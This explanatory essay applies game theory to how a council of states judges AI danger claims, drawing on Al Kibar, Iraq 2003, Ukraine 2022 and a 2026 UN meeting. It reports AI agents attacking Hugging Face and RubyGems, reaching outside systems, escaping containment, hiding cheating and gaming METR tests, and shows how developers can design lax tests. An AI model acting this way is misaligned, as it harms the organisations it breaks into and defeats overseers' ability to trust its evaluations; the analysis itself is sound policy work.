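Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by going to war, whoever wins. The stronger state has an 80% chance of winning, so it expects 70 from a war and its opponent expects 10. Any settlement that gives the stronger state between 70 and 90 is better for both than fighting. But if the opponent wrongly believes the chances are even, it expects 40 from a war and will refuse anything less. Together the two sides now demand at least 110, which is more than the 100 in dispute, so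 no settlement is possible.

The stronger state can't prevent this by telling its opponent the truth, because a state with only an even chance of winning would also gain by claiming an 80% chance. Game Theory 101's *How does incomplete information cause war?* argues that weak states always have reasons to bluff, so talk conveys nothing meaningful.

A government with a powerful AI system often has two audiences. It gains by exaggerating the system's abilities to a military rival and by playing them down to a regulator, or to neighbours who might demand a suspension. When both audiences sit on one council, anything the government says to impress the rival will alarm the others. It may then lose least by saying nothing, even if it has found nothing terrible.

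### When openness exposes a state to attack

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, study a case in which a state has nothing to hide about the matter under inspection and still refuses the inspectors. In their model, one state may arm in secret, and the other may respond with war or an arms race. They could instead make a deal, in which the first state gets better terms in return for restraint. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the first state keeps its side of the deal if

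[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ × *W* − *k*.

λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other party detects an attempt that has not succeeded. *S* is the largest reward the other party can offer for compliance, *W* is the gain from arming successfully rather than being punished, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

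If λ is 20%, *S* is 10, *W* is 45 and *k* is 1, the right side is 8 and the left side is 2 + 8τ, so the monitoring must catch at least 75% of attempts. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.

They also describe a security requirement. Inspectors who visit a military base to look for banned weapons may learn how to attack it. Suppose the inspecting state would learn so much from any monitoring that catches more than 60% of attempts to cheat that it would rather attack than keep the deal. No level of openness then satisfies both sides. If the limit were 90%, anything between 75% and 90% would work. Coe and Vaynman show that without this trade-off, the two states could always find a deal, however great the temptation to cheat.

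Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what they revealed to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured the rest of the world, and this contributed to the 2003 war. A council could make the same mistake if it treats every refusal as an admission of guilt.

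Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be mild when inspectors visit civilian companies in an open society, and severe when what they inspect is small, quick to produce, similar to civilian products or close to other secrets. Frontier AI partly fits both cases. The leading American developers are civilian companies in a country with a free press. But a bank and an attacker can use the same model, and if Anthropic's engineers help the NSA use Mythos, an inspector at the company might come across intelligence work. Separating that work from the ordinary testing facilities would make inspection safer to accept.

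### When more knowledge makes a race more dangerous

A council is not always better off if the informed member speaks, although the argument so far has assumed that it is. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising violations of international rules often weakens the rules, because it shows how common cheating is and makes other states feel more threatened by it.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman reached a related result for AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, whose set-up *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises, several teams race to build a transformative AI system. Each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random between zero and some maximum. The team then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and each unit of safety reduces its progress by one unit. The team with the highest capability minus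 safety wins, and its safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster. In different versions of the model, teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

The remaining parameter is enmity, written *e*. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, so at full enmity (*e* = 1) it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

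Suppose two teams' capabilities are public, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. If the other team accepts defeat, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. To overtake, it must cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which is then its expected payoff from winning. The two payoffs are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so this is the highest safety (up to the maximum of 1) the leader can choose without giving the other team a reason to overtake. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a lead of 0.1 means a 90% chance of disaster.

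Averaging over all possible capabilities gives these risks of disaster for two teams:

| What the teams know | Full enmity, capabilities from 0 to 1 | Half enmity, capabilities from 0 to 1 | Full enmity, capabilities from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 42% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities, and in these examples ignorance is safest. But real developers already know a good deal about their own models, so a council considering disclosure is choosing between the second row and the third. Sharing can then leave the risk unchanged, lower it or raise it, depending on how much the teams mind losing and how far apart their capabilities may be.

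The model also assumes that the team with the higher score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager instead assume that a lead only improves a team's chances. They compare the same three states of knowledge and find that revealing capabilities has two opposing effects. Teams that learn they are far apart can be more cautious, while teams that learn they are close cut safety to get ahead. Which effect is larger depends partly on how much a small lead improves the chance of winning.

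Both models assume that more safety means less speed, and both are about revealing who is ahead, whereas a council usually wants to know how dangerous a system is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives grounds for pessimism about the effect of that knowledge too. In its model, a catastrophe would hit every player equally, so its size cancels out when each decides whether to wait or deploy. If so, even excellent evidence of danger would slow nobody down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the view that racing serves a state's own interest, because haste is risky and one side's racing encourages the other to race. On that view, evidence of danger could change a government's decision by showing that it had misjudged its own interest. A cautious council might therefore ask members to share failures and near misses before it asks them to publish how far ahead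 they are.

### The reactor at Al Kibar

On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Al Kibar in the Syrian desert. The United States said it was a nuclear reactor that North Korea had helped build. Syria had never declared it to the IAEA, whose Board of Governors has 35 member states. Israel and the United States were the informed members. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* reports that American intelligence had collected information on nuclear cooperation between Syria and North Korea since 2001, and concluded in the spring of 2007 that the building was a reactor. The United States told the IAEA on 24 April 2008, more than seven months after the raid.

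The silence before the raid kept the IAEA from establishing the facts before anyone used force, as its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, complained in UN News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief dispatches team to Syria* (2008). The Board also could not try demanding an inspection or threatening sanctions. There was some time for this, because by the American account the reactor was not yet operating and contained no nuclear material.

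Inspectors lost evidence because of the silence after the raid. By the time they arrived in June 2008, Syria had bulldozed much of a hill over the remains and put up a new building on top (Schulte 2010, *Uncovering Syria's Covert Reactor*). They still found particles of man-made uranium that Syria had not declared. Syria refused to let them visit three other suspect sites, and satellite pictures later showed what looked like clean-up work there. In November 2009 the IAEA reported essentially no progress. It did not conclude that the building had very likely been a reactor until May 2011.

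Schulte, the American ambassador to the IAEA at the time of the raid, blames the stalemate on Syria. He is right that Syria buried the site and refused access, and it might have refused just as firmly in September 2007. But an early request would have come when less new earth covered the ruins, and the Board would have learned something even from a refusal at that point.

Speaking earlier carried risks too. Before the raid, a request for inspection would have told Syria that someone had discovered the site, and might have revealed how. Syria could then have moved equipment, strengthened its air defences or hurried to load fuel, and an attack on a fuelled reactor could have spread radioactive material. After the raid, the main danger was war. The Washington Times (2008) quotes a senior intelligence official as saying that the first concern had been to prevent a broader confrontation in the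 Middle East. By keeping quiet, the United States and Israel made it easier for Syria not to retaliate.

According to The Washington Times' *Nuclear disclosure* (2008), Bush administration officials said the silence ended because of pressure from Congress and rising tension in the region, while congressional aides suspected an attempt to protect the nuclear talks with North Korea from critics. Either way, the timing suited the American government and does not seem to have depended on the IAEA's need for evidence.

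Better protection for secrets would probably not have solved this. The IAEA was already using intelligence from the United States and other members in its investigation of Iran at the time, according to Ynet's *IAEA head slams US for holding back info on Syrian reactor*. The agency could keep a source secret, but it could hardly investigate Al Kibar without asking Syria for access, and the Americans feared Syria's reaction. ElBaradei also pointed out, in UN News' *UN nuclear agency to probe claim on Syrian installation bombed by Israel*, that the agency had to report its findings to the Board and the Security Council.

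The case for silence was strongest in the first weeks after the raid, when retaliation was most likely, but fresh evidence was also easiest to destroy then. A bombed building can't be copied, but after an AI incident the informed member could avoid part of this problem by copying the system's logs at once and keeping them sealed until it is safer to talk.

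## When the others cannot check what they are told

Once the United States had told the IAEA about Al Kibar, inspectors could at least visit the site and look for uranium. A council that hears a claim about an AI system often has no site to visit. Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it. Such statements can still be worth hearing. A pilot who radios her altitude to the control tower could just as easily lie, but she wants to avoid a collision as much as the controller does. How much a listener can learn depends on how far the speaker's interests differ from its own.

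### From "safe" to "below 0.7"

In the council of five, A wants to allow the system whether or not it is dangerous. If the other four believed A whenever it said "safe", A would say "safe" about a dangerous system too, to get it allowed. The four therefore learn nothing from hearing "safe". They still put the chance of danger at 60%, above their limit of 50%, so they suspend the system.

This also leaves A worse off. If the system is safe, all five members would want to keep it running, but nothing A can say will persuade the others. A promise to be honest doesn't help, because a dishonest A would make the same promise.

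Most real conflicts of interest are only partial. Suppose the danger has a severity between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the host knows how severe it is. The council chooses a response between 0, which means doing nothing, and 1, which means shutting the system down everywhere. It wants the response to match the severity. The host wants a response 0.1 weaker, perhaps because its own companies would bear most of the cost. Each side wants the response to be as close as possible to its own ideal, and the council knows the size of the gap.

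The host can't credibly report the exact severity. When the severity is 0.6, the host wants a response of 0.5, so it would report 0.5 if the council believed its reports. If the council realized this and added 0.1 to every report, the host would subtract another 0.1.

In the model from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Here the host can credibly say only "below 0.7" or "above 0.7". If the host says "below 0.7", the council knows that the severity is between 0 and 0.7 and responds with the midpoint, 0.35. If the host says "above 0.7", the council responds with 0.85.

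The boundary must lie where the host is indifferent between saying "below" and "above". At a severity of 0.7, the host wants a response of 0.6, which is halfway between the council's two possible responses, 0.35 and 0.85. At 0.69 it slightly prefers the weaker response and truthfully says "below", and at 0.71 it slightly prefers the stronger one and truthfully says "above". A boundary at 0.5 would not work, because the host would sometimes lie. The council would respond with 0.25 or 0.75, and at a severity of 0.55 the host wants 0.45, which is closer to 0.25, so it would falsely say "below 0.5".

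If the host wants a response weaker by *b*, the boundary between two ranges lies at 0.5 + 2*b*. If *b* is only 0.05, the host can credibly distinguish three ranges, which meet at about 0.53 and 0.87. Once *b* reaches 0.25, the boundary reaches 1 and the host can say nothing useful. The council can also learn less than the model allows. If it ignores everything the host says, the host has no reason to choose its words carefully, and the council is then right to ignore them.

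In this example the host's alarms are more precise than its reassurances. "Above 0.7" narrows the severity to a range of 0.3, while "below 0.7" could mean a trivial problem or a fairly serious one.

The two vague statements are still much better than silence. With no information, the council would respond with 0.5 and miss the right response by 0.25 on average. With the two statements, it misses by 0.145 on average, and its response misses the host's ideal by an average of 0.165. If the host could commit to reporting the exact truth, the response would always miss the host's ideal by just 0.1, so even a host that would shade its reports has a reason to want someone to check them.

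A little independent evidence may help the council less than it expects. In *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, Moreno de Barreda (2010) gave the decision maker in Crawford and Sobel's model an imperfect signal of their own and found that this can make the expert's messages less informative. This may be because a listener with other evidence reacts less to each message, so the expert has to exaggerate more to have the same effect.

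### What can make words credible

An action is more convincing than words if it would cost a liar more than an honest speaker. Suppose A gains 10 if the council allows its system, and offers to forfeit 30 if the system causes serious harm within a year. If a dangerous system has a 50% chance of causing such harm, the offer would cost a lying A 15 on average, more than the 10 it gains. If the system is safe, A expects to pay almost nothing, so the other four can believe A when it makes the offer. Kartik's *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* contrasts signals whose cost depends on what the sender knows with burning money, which costs every sender the same. Sponsoring an expensive safety conference is close to burning money, because a developer pays the same whatever its tests have found.

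A guarantee like this works only if the harm would appear in time and A could pay for it. It would not work for a pandemic, because nobody can post a large enough bond.

Fines for false statements to a regulator are another way to make lying expensive. Most theory, according to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, studies either cheap talk or evidence that a speaker can withhold but not falsify, although many situations lie between the two. A company that files a signed safety report is in between if someone might later compare the report with its records. (Genuine evidence can mislead too, if the speaker selects it.)

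Reputation can also help. Suppose the four think there is a probability *q* that A is a member that admits any danger it finds, and that otherwise A always says "safe". A then always says "safe" if the system is safe, and says so with probability 1 − *q* if it is dangerous. Hearing "safe" therefore multiplies the odds of danger, which start at 3 to 2, by 1 − *q*. If *q* is at least one third, the odds fall to even or lower and the four will allow the system. A more cautious member, who accepts only a 10% chance of danger, would need *q* to be about 93%.

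Reputation works best for small, repeated questions whose answers soon become known. It is weaker for a single decision with enormous stakes, because a member may be willing to damage its reputation over that decision. A council may also never find out who was right. If it suspends a system, nobody learns whether the system would have caused harm, and a warning that leads to a timely repair can look like a false alarm afterwards.

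Statements against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. In the council of five, A would normally avoid calling its own system dangerous, so if it did, the others would have good reason to believe it. But the speaker's interest can be hard to identify. A company may admit a fault because it expects the resulting rules to hurt a smaller competitor more, or because a journalist already knows about it.

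Adding a second informed source whose interests oppose A's can be useless. If a sixth member knew as much as A and wanted to suspend the system in every case, it would always say "dangerous" while A always said "safe", and the other four would learn nothing from either.

Two sources are better than one when each has only a partial conflict with the council. Suppose a rival state also knows the severity and wants a response 0.1 stronger than the council does. The host can then credibly say whether the severity is above 0.8, and the rival can credibly say whether it is below 0.2. This lets the council distinguish three ranges of severity, to which it responds with 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. Its average error falls from 0.145 to 0.11. This works only if the rival knows the system independently, which is rare with frontier models. If the rival's knowledge comes from the host's briefing, the council still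 has only one source.

### Iraq in 2003 and Ukraine in 2022

Cheap talk theory usually assumes that the speaker knows the truth. Governments can also be sincerely wrong.

On 5 February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons, was hiding chemical weapons and was trying to obtain aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. He showed satellite pictures, played intercepted conversations and said that solid sources supported every statement. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March. The American-led Iraq Survey Group later found no stockpiles of these weapons and no revived nuclear programme.

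In late 2021 the United States began warning its allies that Russia might be preparing a large invasion of Ukraine. French and German officials doubted that Vladimir Putin would go through with it, and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, asked Western leaders not to spread panic. On 17 February 2022 US Secretary of State Antony Blinken told the UN Security Council that Russia planned to manufacture a pretext and then attack Ukraine, including Kyiv, with missiles, cyberattacks and ground forces. Russia invaded a week later.

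A member that relied on reputation would probably have judged both cases wrongly. In 2003 the United States could point to the Cuban missile crisis, when its evidence had been sound, while Iraq had a record of deceiving inspectors. By 2022 the United States had damaged its reputation with its mistaken claims about Iraq. Blinken acknowledged this in his speech and said that he had come to prevent a war, not to start one.

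In 2003 the Council had a better source of information, because inspectors had been back in Iraq since November. Nine days before Powell's speech, Mohamed ElBaradei of the IAEA told members that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and that the aluminium tubes appeared to fit Iraq's explanation that they were for rockets. On 14 February Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, reported that his teams had found none in more than 400 inspections, except a small number of empty chemical munitions. On 7 March ElBaradei reported that documents offered as evidence of an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic.

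An inspection was more likely to find nothing if Iraq had no banned weapons than if it had them, so 400 inspections that found nothing should have considerably lowered a listener's confidence that Iraq had them. The inspections did not prove that Iraq had none, since inspectors can miss a well-hidden laboratory, and Blix also said that Iraq had failed to account for many banned weapons from its past.

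In 2022 private satellite companies published pictures of the Russian build-up, so anyone could see that the troops were there. But the pictures did not show whether Putin meant to invade, which was what the allies doubted.

Blinken's warning was also easier to prove wrong. He described particular steps that he said Russia would take in the coming days, and a month without an attack would have embarrassed him badly. A failed search could almost never disprove Powell's claims, since his audience could always suppose that Iraq had hidden the weapons too well.

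The speakers' interests differed too, though less clearly. In 2003 the United States wanted support for an invasion it was already preparing. In 2022 it had ruled out sending troops to fight in Ukraine, and it moved its diplomats out of Kyiv, a disruptive step that would have looked foolish if no attack had come. It still had something to gain from raising the alarm, such as allied agreement on sanctions and German pressure on Russia's new gas pipeline.

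Members could also compare the harm of acting on a false warning with the harm of waiting. Blix estimated in March 2003 that the remaining disarmament work would take months, a small delay compared with the harm of a mistaken war. In 2022, waiting for certainty meant waiting until Russia attacked, whereas drafting sanctions and moving staff early would have done little harm if no attack had come.

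Most of Powell's listeners had no access to some of the most important facts about his claims. The story of the mobile factories came mainly from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who later admitted he had made it up. German intelligence had questioned him and doubted him, but the public learned of those doubts only after the invasion. Powell seems to have believed most of what he said, and later called the speech a blot on his record. Even the 2022 warning was only partly right, because American officials also expected Kyiv to fall quickly. In both cases, asking who else could check the claim was more useful than asking whether the speaker was sincere, but two cases are too few to establish a rule, especially when everyone now knows how they ended.

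### The Security Council on 23 September 2026

France convened the Council's meeting on AI and international security in September 2026. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as the first to focus specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The members were in roughly the position of the four outsiders, with three company heads in place of A.

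Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI could go "very badly" if people lost control of it or if a small group used it to gain unjust power, according to The New Republic's *Tech Bosses Warn U.N. AI Is "Risk to Humanity as a Whole"*. He said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could align, monitor and control them. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he asked for common standards for measuring capabilities, fast incident reporting and secure channels for sharing new vulnerabilities. He also warned against blind optimism and "doomerism", according to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026).

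Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the main risks were misuse of models, for example to make biological weapons, and loss of control over the models. He proposed narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common testing standards, a system for reporting serious incidents to others, and ways for states to assess frontier models and verify commitments.

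After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company's Clément Delangue asked for mandatory sharing of full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did. He argued against "fear-based narratives" and for open-source AI. He said his company had defended itself with a Chinese model because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools, according to *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* in The Indian Express.

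An insincere company would also have reason to make many of these statements. Amodei cited a new molecular machine that Anthropic had announced, and ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) quotes his claim that Anthropic has "the best track record in the industry" for preventing these risks. Delangue's case for open-source AI suits his business, which is a platform for sharing models. Altman and Amodei both promised to slow down if necessary, but neither pledge, as reported, included a threshold or a date. ABC News points out that both companies had released new models in the week since they first called for the industry to "pace the frontier". Those models may have been safe, but without a threshold the Council could not tell whether the companies were keeping their pledges.

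Altman probably went furthest against his own interest when he said that competition did not prevent OpenAI from slowing down. A developer that releases a dangerous model would like to blame its competitors, and Altman gave up much of that excuse. His claim is also more believable because Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI and a critic of the companies, told the same meeting that the companies could slow down if they chose to. Altman also said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. This conceded less power than it seems to, because it did not commit him to accepting any particular authority.

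Amodei's request for verification would burden his company if states took it up, because outsiders would then examine its models and promises. But states were unlikely to do so soon. Arab News reports that a day earlier, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. A company risks little by asking for rules that its own government has just refused, so the request was weaker evidence of sincerity than it would have been if the government had been willing to adopt them.

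Delangue discussed a successful attack on his own company, which is awkward for a business that hosts other people's models. It was also embarrassing for an American firm to tell the Council that a Chinese tool had served it better. But both statements supported his argument for open models and fewer restrictions, so they were only partly against his interest. Mandatory traces would probably burden agent developers more than Hugging Face.

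The Council had already learned more from the companies' admissions outside the chamber than it did from the speeches. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached other organisations' real systems during tests, Stanciuc writes, and OpenAI had confirmed that its agents were involved in a May incident at RubyGems, a service for sharing software. Such an admission deserves most weight when nobody else could have exposed the facts. OpenAI could hardly have denied the attack on Hugging Face, because Hugging Face had published its own account and counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. While the Council was meeting, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June and reached non-public files.

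### Whether the warnings are advertising

Many people suspect that warnings from AI companies are a form of marketing, since a product that could endanger humanity must be powerful. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, adds two possible commercial motives. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thinks that the companies want to please investors before selling shares to the public, and that they are building a "moat" against smaller competitors by presenting themselves as the safe choice. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's AI testing centre, says that the companies want to set the terms of their own audits and choose the auditors, and are not asking for more oversight from that centre.

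Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, complains instead that talk of human extinction distracts from present dangers, including the use of AI in weapons that already kill people.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. He also shows that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. Some former employees accepted large losses to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

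This is good evidence that the fear is sincere and did not begin as a sales technique. Kokotajlo's choice is a costly signal of the kind Kartik describes, because someone who did not believe the warning would have had little reason to risk the money. The same evidence is weaker support for the fear being correct, because experts can share a mistake, and Alexander notes that Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern AI, is not worried. LeCun also runs an AI company, so commercial interest could bias his reassurance as easily as it could bias other people's warnings.

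Sincerity also doesn't refute Rolfes and Stosz's argument. A chief executive can honestly believe that AI is dangerous and still prefer the rules that suit his company. Kokotajlo himself told the Associated Press that the companies' talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" political will for action.

Bengio himself raised the suspicion of a marketing stunt in the Council, and answered that independent experts had validated the agents' dangerous behaviour, which included escaping containment and changing answers to hide cheating. Members therefore did not have to trust Altman or Amodei about that behaviour, but they had almost nothing except a company's word that its next model would be safe. A pledge to withhold that model until a named institute had tested it and published the result would have been easier to believe, because any member could have seen whether the company kept the pledge.

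## When the informed member chooses the evidence

When a developer gives a council its test records, the council has more than the developer's word. But genuine records can still mislead, because the developer chose which tests to run and which results to hand over. A developer can withhold verifiable evidence but not fake it, so the council has to work out what it hasn't seen.

### Apples, diamonds and bad news

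Sometimes the council can work out everything the informed member is holding back. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold anything from no apples to 100. The seller knows how many are in each box and cannot lie, but he can be as vague as he likes. If he says that a box holds at least six apples, a sensible customer concludes that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, the customer concludes that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number.

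The same reasoning could push a host state to open its files. Suppose a test gives each system a safety score from 0 to 100, and every host wants its system to look as safe as possible. A host with a score of 100 publishes it. The other members then infer that any silent host scored 99 or less, so a host with 99 gains by publishing too, and so on down the scale. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gets the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data. He describes the customer's attitude as "extreme skepticism", because the customer assumes that any information the salesman withholds is very unfavourable.

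Grossman extends the argument to qualities that are too costly to check, such as how well a factory built a car. The seller can still guarantee the car against breakdown, and customers will be suspicious of a seller who offers less than a full guarantee. Similarly, if A could afford to promise compensation for any harm but refused, the other four would have reason to worry.

If unravelling always worked, a law against lying would make a law compelling disclosure unnecessary. But unravelling depends on premises that a council on AI can't take for granted. One is that the council can check the evidence easily. Anyone with a scale can check a diamond's weight, but not a promise that a product will "make the buyer happy". Similarly, the council could check a log of 500 attempts to break out of a test network more easily than a statement that a model is safe.

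The member holding the evidence must also lose nothing by showing it, which is not true of a member with an informant to protect. Rivals and regulators must agree on what counts as good news. The council must be willing to act on its suspicion and suspend a system because its host said nothing.

The weakest premise is probably that everyone knows the member has the evidence. Milgrom points out that the customer in his model must be able to verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". A developer can usually prove that it ran a test, but proving that it ran no others is much harder.

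### When A may have nothing to show

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not affect the firm's future earnings. One explanation that later work takes from his paper is that investors cannot tell a manager hiding a bad forecast from one who has none.

Suppose A must now test its system to find out whether it is dangerous. The tests give conclusive evidence 70% of the time and nothing useful otherwise. A shares the evidence if it shows the system is safe, and stays silent if it shows the system is dangerous or if the tests were inconclusive. The table gives the number of silent cases among a hundred systems, for a council that starts with its usual 60% chance of danger and for a more trusting one that starts at 20%.

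| Silent cases per hundred systems | Starting at 60% | Starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, and A knows it | 42 | 14 |
| Dangerous, but A has no evidence | 18 | 6 |
| Safe, but A has no evidence | 12 | 24 |
| Total | 72 | 44 |
| Chance of danger after silence | 83% | 45% |

The council that starts at 60% suspends every system on which A is silent. This stops all the dangerous ones, but also 12 safe ones that A could not prove safe. The council that starts at 20% ends at 45%, which is within its limit of 50%, so it allows all 44 systems on which A is silent, including 14 that A knows are dangerous. It does so even though it reasons correctly and knows that A hides bad results.

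Selective silence is therefore most useful to A when the other members already feel fairly safe. With these numbers, the council suspends a silent member's system only if it initially put the chance of danger above 23%. A more cautious member, who accepts only a 10% chance of danger, would leave the system running after A's silence only if its initial estimate was about 3% or below.

The council can protect itself by finding out how often A has evidence, even if it never sees the evidence. Starting from a 20% chance of danger, it would suspend the system if it knew that A's tests were conclusive more than 75% of the time. A longer silence is also stronger evidence of danger, so the council might be wrong to ignore silence in the sixth month of testing even if it ignored it in the first week. If A runs a second, independent round of tests, the chance that at least one round was conclusive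 rises to 91%, and continued silence raises the chance of danger from 20% to 74%.

A member can also withhold only some of its results. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the customer has time to review only a few of the salesman's data points. The salesman shows the best ones, so the customer should assume the rest are no better than the weakest he has seen.

This can make a genuine pass very weak evidence of safety. In the test that nine in ten safe systems and three in ten dangerous ones pass, a single pass lowers the chance of danger from 60% to 33%. Suppose A runs the test five times and shows the council one pass. If the runs are independent, a dangerous system has an 83% chance of passing at least once, and a safe one is almost certain to. The pass then lowers the chance of danger only to 56%, and the council should suspend the system, but it would allow the system if it didn't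 know about the other four runs.

### A test that most dangerous systems pass

A can influence the council by designing the test, even if A must report every result. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, explain this with a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate, but the law makes him report everything he finds. His best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions.

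For the council of five, A's best test passes every safe system and two thirds of the dangerous ones. Out of a hundred systems, 40 safe and 40 dangerous ones pass. A system that passes has a 50% chance of being dangerous, which is just within the council's limit, so the council allows all 80. It would allow only 40 if the test made no errors, and none if there were no test.

A designs the test so that a pass leaves the council exactly at its limit. If a pass left only a 45% chance of danger, A could redesign the test to pass a few more dangerous systems, and the council would still allow them. A failure is completely reliable evidence of danger, because A has no reason to let a safe system fail.

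| Test, for a hundred systems | Dangerous systems allowed | Safe systems suspended |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 40 |
| A's test, with the council's limit at 50% | 40 | 0 |
| A's test, with the council's limit at 10% | about 4 | 0 |
| A test without errors | 0 | 0 |

If the council thinks both kinds of mistake are equally bad, only A benefits from the test, since the council makes 40 mistakes with or without it.

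A stricter limit forces A to design a better test. If the council allows a system only at a 10% chance of danger or less, no more than about 4 of the 60 dangerous systems can pass. A council could therefore gain by announcing a stricter limit than its real one before A designs the test. It would then have to keep to the announced limit. If a system that passed A's test still had a 40% chance of being dangerous, a council whose real limit is 50% would be tempted to allow it.

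Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that A designs the test before it knows whether its system is safe. A host that already knew its system was safe might choose a strict test to prove it, so a lax test would be a warning sign. They also assume that the council understands the test. This is doubtful for frontier models, because nobody has a hundred systems already known to be safe or dangerous on which to measure how many dangerous ones pass. A council that mistakes a lax test for a strict one could do worse than in the table.

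### Choosing whom to persuade

The informed member may need to convince only some of the other members with evidence. In *Consensus building*, Caillaud and Tirole (2007) study a sponsor who needs a group's approval and decides which members receive a detailed report. Reading the report takes time and effort, and members can vote without reading it.

Suppose members B and C must both approve a system. Each has a 40% chance of benefiting from it and a 60% chance of losing the same amount, so without more information both refuse. In 30 cases out of 100, both would benefit. A, the informed member, gives the report only to B, who approves in the 40 cases where B benefits. C hasn't read the report but can work out that it would benefit in 30 of those 40 cases, or 75%, so it approves too. A gets approval in 40 cases instead of the 30 it would get if both read the report. In the other 10 cases, the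 system harms C.

Caillaud and Tirole call a member like B an "informational pivot". On a council deciding about AI, the pivot might be an ally with a respected testing institute. The other members would need to ask whether that ally would bear the same harms as they would, and whether its tests were competent. Sending everyone the report would help if reading it takes little effort. In this example, C would read it if the effort were a smaller burden to C than a quarter of what C stands to lose.

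Adding members with a veto can even make it easier for the sponsor to win approval. A member who is too sceptical to open the report may agree to read it, or approve it without reading, once a colleague with similar interests has read and approved it.

A public test can also be used to divide the members. In an invented example, a system will expose the power grid of one of three members to attack, and each is equally likely to be the victim. The victim loses 3 and the other two gain 1 each. Without a test, each member expects to lose 1/3, so all three refuse. A then runs a perfectly accurate test that identifies the victim. Whoever it is, the other two vote to allow the system, so under majority voting the council always allows it. Each member then loses 1/3 on average, when refusing would have avoided any loss.

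*Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) shows more generally that a politician can design a public test so that different results persuade different winning coalitions. Under simple majority rule, this can leave most voters worse off. The paper also identifies when most voters would prefer to require a larger majority or unanimity. In the power grid case, the victim would block the system under a unanimity rule.

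### Eleven hours or 270

Whoever tests an AI model makes the same kinds of choices as A. They choose the tasks, how hard to try to draw out the model's full ability, how to score its answers, and what score counts as dangerous. Without falsifying anything, a developer that wants to reassure a regulator could pick tasks the model is bad at, give it few tools or attempts, count doubtful successes as failures, or set the danger threshold high. To impress investors, it could do the reverse.

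The scoring rule alone greatly changed the result when METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a human would need, that the model completes in half of its attempts. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

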